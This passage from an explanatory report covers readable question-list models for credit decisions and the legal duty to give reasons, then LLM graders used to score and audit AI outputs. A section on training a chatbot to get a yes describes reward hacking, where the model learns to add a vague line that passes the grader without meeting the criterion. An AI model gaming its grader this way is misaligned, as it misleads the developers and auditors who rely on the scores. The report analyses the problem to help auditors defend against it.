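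Anyone can find this bias by counting the predictions in each class, and the word counts already showed that the records contained usable information. Butler and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the role of the readable features when they write that the features expose the bias. The features do allow someone to check each question for the same fault. If Haiku answered yes to a question for four fifths of both groups, the counts in step 3 would show it. A credit officer can also compare any single answer with the credit report.

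### Features that need no language model

To decide whether a revolving burden is above 40, a computer only has to compare two numbers:

a₁(x) = 1 if burden(x) > 40, and 0 otherwise.

Once the search has produced the list, a lender can therefore stop using the language model. This removes the opaque stage, so a person can follow the whole calculation by hand, from the credit record to the decision.

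The researchers kept Haiku as the answering model and did not report how often its answers matched the numbers. They recommend checking the answers separately, which would take little work here because code could verify all 5,000 answers for the 500 records. The check would be worthwhile because they attribute Haiku's poor direct forecasts to unreliable reasoning about numbers in text. A lender that switched to code for answering the questions should also refit the weights, since Haiku's mistakes may have affected them.

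If code can answer the questions, the language model may not have been needed. It proposed the thresholds, but standard statistical methods can find thresholds too. The paper doesn't compare the method with a model fitted directly to the numerical columns, which might have done as well or better. So the experiment shows that a language model can find a short, readable rule, but it doesn't show that a lender with a table of numbers needs a language model to find one. Butler and colleagues think the method's main advantage is with raw text, which has no columns to use.

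Thresholds also have a drawback, because a small change in burden can affect the estimate more than a large one. If an applicant with a burden of 40 has a 40% estimated probability of being at risk, a rise to 41 multiplies the odds by e^0.652 ≈ 1.92 and raises the probability to 56%. A further rise to 95 leaves the probability at 56%.

Even a correctly computed feature can be mislabeled. Credit reports don't normally list "illegal trades", and the phrase is almost certainly a garbled version of "delinquent", the usual term for an account with late payments. A lender that copied the label into a refusal letter would accuse the applicant of illegal activity when she had only paid a bill late.

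### A letter that sounds evasive

Suppose the lender also asks applicants to explain any missed payments in a letter, and has the language model answer the question "Does the explanation sound evasive?" Code can't check the answer, and two loan officers might well disagree about the same letter. The model's answer may actually depend on the letter's length, or on unidiomatic English. If it depends on unidiomatic English, the feature would count against many immigrants while being labelled as a measure of evasiveness.

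An applicant can dispute a revolving burden of 46 by producing her card statements, but she has no document to prove that she wasn't evasive. The lender could instead ask whether her letter gives a cause for each missed payment. Someone still has to read the letter to answer that, but both sides can check the answer against the text, as a doctor can check the answers to the clinical questions against the record.

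### Specific reasons under US law

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Act's legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants should learn the specific problem, such as a recent change of job, and not only that they don't meet the lender's standards. Regulation B implements the Act. The official comment on it from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the principal reasons even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a stated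 reason.

The comments allow several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average applicant. For a question feature with a hard answer, the difference is

wⱼ(aⱼ − āⱼ),

where āⱼ is the share of all applicants who get a yes. Suppose 45% of applicants have a burden above 40 and 10% have a recent late payment. For someone with both, the burden contributes 0.652 × 0.55 = 0.36 and the late payment 0.505 × 0.90 = 0.45, so the late payment comes first despite its smaller weight. This method favours rare answers, and because a rare yes is also more likely to be a random error, such errors will tend to turn up among the stated reasons.

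"The model answered yes to question 7" would not meet this standard, because it doesn't name a factor. If the question asks about a specific factor, the lender can name that factor in the notice. The seventh feature on the credit list, for example, concerns accounts insolvent for over 60 days. Butler and colleagues describe their explanations as structured to support such notices, but add that establishing legal validity would require audits of fairness, proxy discrimination and the rules themselves, which they did not attempt.

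It is more doubtful whether a lender can give "evasive explanation of missed payments" as a reason. The lender might argue that this names the factor it scored and that it need not say more, but the name also has to be accurate. Regulation B's Appendix C, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, says that a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". By the same logic, a lender can't give evasiveness as the reason if its answering model is actually responding to unidiomatic English. Whether an answer is faithful to the question therefore matters legally, and a lender that hasn't tested this doesn't know whether its notices are true.

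The law has always allowed loan officers to make credit decisions even though their reasoning can't be inspected. When a person makes the decision, the CFPB's comments require the stated reasons to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. Applied to a language model, that rule might require the lender to state what in the letter led the model to answer yes. The comments have separate rules for scoring systems, human judgment and combinations of the two, but they don't specify which rule applies when a machine's judgment is part of a score.

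They can also let errors go unnoticed. If the answering model misclassified a burden of 38 as above 40, a notice that said only "revolving debt" would satisfy the rule on how much to explain, but the applicant would have no figure to dispute.

The CFPB issued two circulars on this duty, which its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The first, on black-box credit models (CFPB, 2022), said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The second (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders that use AI and, on a standard form, tick reasons that don't match the real ones. The Act, Regulation B and the official comments still apply, and the rule in Appendix C covers much of what the second circular did. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that state enforcement and private lawsuits also continue.

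Guidance for banks has a gap at the answering stage. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators revised their advice on managing the risks of statistical models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the advice excludes both simple arithmetic and generative AI. A bank's logistic regression may therefore fall under it while the language model that supplies the inputs does not. The OCC has since given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions, but as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, it sets no new expectations for the banks themselves. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI.)

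Some states go further, including Colorado, whose new rules specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A reviewer can recompute a revolving burden in seconds, but she can only replace the model's answer about the letter with her own opinion.

### The EU ruling on automated credit scoring

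European law requires a fuller explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so telling her the score would hardly have explained the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025.

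The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this, but merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

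"The model answered yes to question 7" is not an adequate reason here either. "Revolving debt" alone would probably also be inadequate, because the customer wouldn't know from it how the lender used the figure. Even the complete list of questions and weights might not be enough, because she would still have to work out what it meant in her case.

With the ten credit rules, a lender could easily do this for her. It could write that her card balances were 46% of her limits, and that if they had been 40% of her limits or less, it would have estimated her risk at 40% instead of 56%.

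To explain the model's answer about the letter, the lender would have to experiment by rewriting one sentence at a time and repeating the question. It might find that the answer changes to no if the applicant says when she lost her job. She could use that information, and the lender could get it without looking inside the language model. But a trivial rewording might also change the answer, and the lender still couldn't say what principle the model had applied. The ruling doesn't settle whether a list of such experiments would count as an explanation.

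## Question lists used to grade and audit AI systems

AI developers and outside auditors also use question lists to judge what AI systems write. The answering model, usually called the grader or judge, answers a list of questions about each output, and a simple formula combines the answers. Two problems are more serious here than with loan letters or clinical notes. The grader may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging, and a developer who trains a model on the grader's answers may teach it to write outputs that get a yes without meeting the criterion.

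### Preference models built from scored questions

Developers train chatbots partly with a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. It is usually a neural network that gives each reply a single unexplained score. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, instead had a language model score each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 questions, such as whether it is factually correct. They added the reply's length and fitted a logistic regression to human choices:

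P(reply 1 preferred) = sigmoid(λ₁d₁ + … + λ₁₄d₁₄),

where dⱼ is the difference between the two replies on feature j and λⱼ is its weight.

The method predicted well for its time. Go and colleagues generated 16 replies to each prompt, had a preference model pick the best, and asked Claude 2 to compare that pick with a random reply from the same 16. Claude 2 favoured the pick 74% of the time when Flan-T5 answered the questions and 81% when GPT-3.5 did. The figure was 59% for an ordinary preference model trained from the same version of Flan-T5.

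The weights are less reassuring, because they depended heavily on which model gave the answers.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| "Fail-to-consider-context" | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Someone who saw only the Flan-T5 column might conclude that people dislike readable replies. The last row is even more misleading, because the prompt defines 10 as taking the context into account, so a high score means the opposite of the row's label. Readers can't discover this without the full prompt, and might conclude that people like replies that ignore the context.

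Individual answers could also be wrong. GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality score to a reply that attributed the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century".

Compositional preference models are now mainly of historical interest because they relied on language models that are long out of date, but the idea of scoring replies criterion by criterion has spread. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe language models that score outputs against lists of criteria, both in benchmarks and as training rewards. They also test a newer kind of grader called a "decision model", which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The language models they compared it with cost at least 16 times as much but were significantly more accurate in only a few comparisons.

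### A harm score with 28 weights

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a safety filter with readable weights. It judges a user's request, not an actual reply. A language model imagines an AI complying with the request and lists the people this might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels every effect by likelihood, severity and whether it would be immediate. The harm score adds up all the effects:

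H = Σ γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(severity) · W(immediacy),

where benefits count as negative and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. If H is above zero, the filter classifies the request as unsafe. The researchers fitted the 28 weights to 500 labelled requests.

The request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" narrowly passed, with an H of −0.05. The largest harm, to people at risk of phishing, added 0.21, while benefits such as better-informed businesses each subtracted up to 0.13. A company that wants a stricter filter can raise the weight on deception and see exactly how the total changes.

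SafetyAnalyst's readability came with almost no loss of accuracy. Its average F1 across six benchmarks was 81.2 out of 100, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4 classifying the requests directly and 71.7 for the best other dedicated filter. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is a poor guide to current filters.

A person can read 28 weights in a minute, but reading the features takes far longer. For a harmful request, the system lists an average of 15 affected groups, with 3.9 harmful actions per group and 3.6 effects per action, which makes roughly 210 harmful effects, plus about as many benefits. By the same calculation, GPT-4o lists about three times as many harmful effects as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so weights fitted to one model's lists wouldn't suit the other's.

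Some of the labels a person reads there hardly affect the decision. When Li and colleagues shuffled the severity labels, F1 on one set of requests fell from 90.9 to 90.7. Shuffling the likelihood labels lowered it to 82.0.

The researchers also asked paid annotators whether the listed features were plausible or reasonable. Acceptance ranged from 54% for harmful effects to 77% for affected groups. Even a plausible effect might never happen, and there is no record to check it against. Omissions are even harder to catch, because readers won't notice a missing danger unless they already know about it. For a request to write a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months, the system listed no physical harm to the infants.

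### Physicians' criteria and a model's grades

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades AI systems' replies against criteria written by people. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians and that it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. A typical criterion describes something the reply should include or avoid. GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. The physicians set how many points each criterion is worth, so no regression is involved.

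Other researchers have used the criteria to audit a commercial product. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, using a median of 12 criteria for each.

OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its judgments with physicians' on 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of cases as met, but a grader that always answered "met" would score only 0.435.

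GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for individual physicians compared with their colleagues. By this measure, the graders agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with one another. But in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, graders reached at most 0.674 on a small overlapping set of cases, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728.

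The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the choice of criterion explains at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting a few bad criteria wouldn't fix it. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases would help only a little, because missing context explains only about 3% of the variation.

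A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only the 34 consensus criteria, out of 48,562 in total. The physicians gave nearly 1,800 grades for each of the 34, which is plenty, but most of the other criteria were written for a single conversation, and a grader's results on one kind may not carry over to the other. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the consensus ones, so no single adjustment can make the two graders' scores comparable.

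Newer tests have begun to supplement HealthBench, which is still in use. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional grades replies with GPT-5.4 and deducts points for long ones, so that models gain less by covering every possible criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. Many of the hard cases were replies that seemed sensible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

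### Do separate criteria get separate scores?

If a grader scores all ten criteria on a list from one overall impression, a reader learns little more from the ten scores than from a single grade. Psychologists call this a halo effect and first documented it in people.

The results for compositional preference models are consistent with a strong halo effect. Most of the models' features were positively correlated, and using the helpfulness score alone gave a win rate of 71%, compared with 74% for all 14 features, a difference within the margin of error. However, good replies are often both accurate and detailed, so correlated scores don't prove that the grader confused the two.

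In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real correlations between criteria, using student essays instead of AI outputs. A statistical model estimated what each score should be, given the essay's quality and the grader's strictness. If the grader judges each criterion separately, the remaining errors should be uncorrelated across criteria. When six of the cheaper models scored five criteria in one request, the median correlation between these errors was 0.31. With a separate request for each criterion, it fell to 0.16.

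Human graders also showed a halo effect. An initial comparison suggested that language models had a stronger halo than trained human graders, but it used different essays and criteria for the two. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and criteria, the result reversed, and no model had a stronger halo than the human grader with the stronger halo of the two. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether models or people have the stronger halo, partly because the second comparison was not planned in advance.

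Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found further evidence against a complete collapse. They studied two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as the models graded news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They split the data in half and, for each criterion, separately identified internal features in each half that were active mostly for good summaries or mostly for bad ones.

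| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap, same criterion in both halves | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average overlap, different criteria | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The two rows would be about equal if the models had used one general impression. Qwen clearly distinguished the criteria, and Gemma did so less clearly. The models' scores on different criteria also related to each other more like experts' scores than like those of crowd workers, who rated the four criteria almost interchangeably.

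The evidence therefore supports a partial halo effect that varies between models, and asking about each criterion in a separate request is an easy way to reduce it. Separate requests can't help when the criteria overlap. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had a language model classify the mistakes of twelve other models, and 50.1% of the mistakes fitted more than one category. The program recorded only the first category that applied, so the order in which it checked the categories largely determined the result. Swapping two categories changed the most common type of mistake for eleven of the twelve models. Asking about every category and recording every yes would have avoided this dependence on order.

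### Errors that the grader shares

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because it learned a common mistake from the internet. A grader trained on much the same text may have learned the same mistake. It would then answer yes to the list's question about accuracy, and the audit would miss the error.

Language models often give the same wrong answers on benchmarks, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models used as graders also share errors. They gave the same criteria to three inexpensive language models and to Jev, a decision model. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors.

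Some of these "errors" may be faults in the human labels. On criteria with a rating scale, the graders may also all apply the ratings more strictly than the human labelers did. An auditor who sees four graders agree can't tell whether they are all correct or share a mistake. The study compared graders with one another, not with the models that wrote the outputs, so it doesn't measure how often a grader accepts its own mistakes. That risk is presumably greatest when the grader and the audited model come from the same developer. In such cases, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader.

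### Training a model to get a yes

For example, a grader might apply the criterion "Does the reply explain when to seek urgent care?" to 1,000 replies, 200 of which do. If it answers yes for 190 of those 200, and wrongly answers yes for 80 of the other 800 because they contain a vague line such as "see a doctor if you are worried", it is right about 910 replies, an accuracy of 91%.

The developer now trains the chatbot to get a yes on this criterion. Adding the vague line is easier than working out which symptoms are urgent, so the chatbot may learn to add it to every reply. If the grader always accepts the line, all 1,000 replies get a yes, but still only 200 deserve it. The grader's accuracy has then fallen from 91% to 20%, although neither the grader nor the question has changed. The 91% was measured on replies from before this training, so it doesn't apply to the new ones.

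*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a trained model may exploit any difference the judge can't detect. It also warns that agreement with human labels doesn't prove a judge is good, because judges blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

A short list of questions may be harder to exploit than an opaque score. Go and colleagues tested this by choosing the best of n replies, for n up to 256, and checking whether the replies also improved according to a separate "gold" preference model. The table gives the rank correlation between the two average scores as n grew.

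| Preference model | Chatbot conversations | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features, GPT-3.5 answers (n up to 16) | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 features, Flan-T5 answers | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ordinary preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

On the Reddit questions, the replies that the ordinary model scored highest barely improved when judged by the gold standard, while those that the feature-based models scored highest kept improving. Go and colleagues attribute this to the feature-based models' few weights and meaningful features. But picking from replies that a model would have written anyway tests the list much less severely than training does, because training can teach the model tricks that it would almost never produce by chance. The gold standard was also a language model, so a trick that wrongly raised its scores as well as the feature-based models' scores would have gone unnoticed.

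### Several graders, human checks and hidden questions

One defence is to use several graders. Karadag and colleagues used five small open models to judge explanations of image classifications. Adding up the five scores reproduced 70.7% of clear human preferences, compared with 63.3% for the best single model. But a majority vote among the same five reproduced only 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from a random ranking. Adding scores may do better partly because it produces fewer ties, which can never match a clear preference.

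Members of a council can still make the same mistakes, especially if they come from one model family. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges from different families disagree 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Asking one grader repeatedly reduces only random variation, though this can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeating a judgement at a setting that allows varied answers changed 13.6% of outcomes.

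An auditor can also keep some questions secret from the developer. In the urgent-care example, a hidden question might be which symptoms the reply lists as needing urgent care. If scores on the published question rise during training but scores on the hidden one don't, the chatbot has probably learned to raise its score without improving its replies. This check fails if the same weakness in the grader affects both questions, as it might if the grader gives high scores to any reply with a confident tone. A hidden question also becomes less useful once developers use its results to choose between versions of their model.

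Human spot-checking is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on another language model. It is most useful if people check a random sample of the outputs that got a yes, including ones that all the graders accepted. Checking only the cases where graders disagree takes less work, but it would miss errors that all the graders share.

### Finding out what a judge rewards

An auditor may also want to examine a model that makes decisions without a published list of questions, such as one that ranks job applicants. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) derive a list from the model's own explanations in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*.

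1. The judge compares many pairs of items and writes down how they differ, and which item is stronger in each respect.
2. Another request to a language model groups these remarks into shared features, such as "security experience".
3. A statistical model uses the remarks to estimate every item's score on every feature.
4. The program discards features whose scores are unreliable.

In the third step, let Δ be the difference between two items on a feature. The model assumes that

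P(judge mentions the feature) = sigmoid(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ),

P(judge prefers the item shown first, if it mentions the feature) = sigmoid(Δ + β),

where γ reflects how readily the judge mentions that feature and β its bias towards the first position. With γ = −2, the judge has a 21% chance of mentioning the feature when the items are equal and a 73% chance when they differ by 3. Silence is therefore also evidence, since it suggests that the items are similar.

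Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with built-in qualities such as years of experience. It recovered all the qualities it was meant to find, while a language model that read the whole collection missed some and blurred others together. The researchers could also measure leakage directly because they had made the qualities nearly independent, so a feature that tracked one should have been uncorrelated with the rest.

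An auditor can break down a language model's overall score for each item into features drawn from the reasons the model gives. This shows what the model rewards, and it suits an auditor who doesn't know in advance what to ask. But the model can give a wrong reason for its choice. If it marks down applicants with foreign names and never mentions names, no feature for names will appear on the list. To find such a bias, the auditor would have to change the name on a letter and ask the model to score it again.

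### What an auditor can check

An auditor who receives only the questions and weights can check very little. The table sets out what each layer allows and requires.

| Layer | What to request | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The full prompt, with definitions, examples and the meaning of each score | Whether people understand the questions the same way, whether any question restates the outcome or overlaps with another, and whether the answers survive rewording and replacement tests |
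| Answers | Every answer for a random sample of outputs, along with the outputs | Accuracy against human answers, separately for each question and for yes and no |
| Weights | All weights with their signs, the intercept and the data used to fit them | Whether the published arithmetic reproduces the decisions, and whether refitting changes a sign |
| Answering model | Its exact version, settings and system prompt, and whether each question gets its own request | Whether rerunning stored outputs gives the same answers, and whether the grader shares a developer with the audited model |

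The details in the last row are easy to neglect because they don't appear on the list. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge whether 600 answers were correct. Design choices rarely affected overall accuracy but strongly affected leniency. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two auditors could therefore use the same published criteria and reach very different pass rates.

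### The cost of checking the answers

The most expensive item in the table is the human answers. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin E with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

randomly chosen outputs. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 ≈ 139. A list of 29 questions, like the one for brain activity, therefore needs 29 × 139 = 4,031 human answers. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 34 hours, which is affordable for most companies. Physicians who need two minutes per answer would take 134 hours.

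This is a minimum, partly because the 95% applies to each question separately. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all 29 fall within their margins is 23%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 354 answers per question, or just over 10,000 in total.

Rare answers also need more data. If only 5% of outputs get a yes, a sample of 139 will contain about seven, too few to estimate how often a yes is correct. Sampling 139 yes outputs and 139 no outputs for each question doubles the total to about 8,000. The human answers can be wrong too. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of items, and reviewers settled the rest. An auditor with a small budget could start with the questions that have the largest weights.

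HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, so 139 answers for each would come to about 6.75 million answers. With a list this long, auditors have to sample the criteria as well as the outputs, and can report only the grader's average accuracy for each type of criterion.

### When to repeat the check

An accuracy of 90% applies only to the answering model, prompt and population of outputs it was measured on. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same providers, and strictness changed significantly in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000, which a school unaware of the switch could have mistaken for a decline in its students' work.

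After a change of model, the auditor can usually reuse the human answers. The new model answers the same questions about the stored outputs, and the auditor compares the results. Regrading just 20 essays would usually have caught four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, but catching the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would have taken about 100. The stored outputs and their human answers should stay private, because developers may otherwise train future graders on them.

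A new population requires new human answers, because the old ones concern a different kind of output. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how departures from edited standard English affect models' verdicts. Informal wording reversed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT model's. A grader checked only on polished English may therefore be much less reliable on ordinary messages. Training the audited model also changes the population, as in the urgent-care example, so the auditor needs a fresh sample after each major round of training.

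### What access to the grader would add

An auditor who is allowed to send the grader new questions can run removal and rewording tests, which a log of past answers doesn't allow. A stored copy of the model is better still, because it can't change during the audit.

Someone with a copy of the model can also examine its internal values. For fluency, Gemma's and Qwen's reported scores disagreed with experts more than chance would predict (α of −0.42 and −0.11). Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features, using expert ratings of 1,280 summaries. On new summaries, these classifiers agreed with the experts much better (α of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen). They beat the reported scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion.

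The models therefore had useful information about fluency that their scores didn't reflect. The grading instructions may partly explain this, because they required summaries to be free of formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. An auditor who found this would have reason to rewrite the criterion before replacing the grader.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reported scores, since only the classifiers learned from expert ratings. Similar training improved the reported scores but did not close the gap. The results also don't prove that the models use these internal features when they choose a score. The features aren't easy to read either, since the published descriptions of Gemma's features mention numbers and code rather than anything a person would recognise as good or bad writing.
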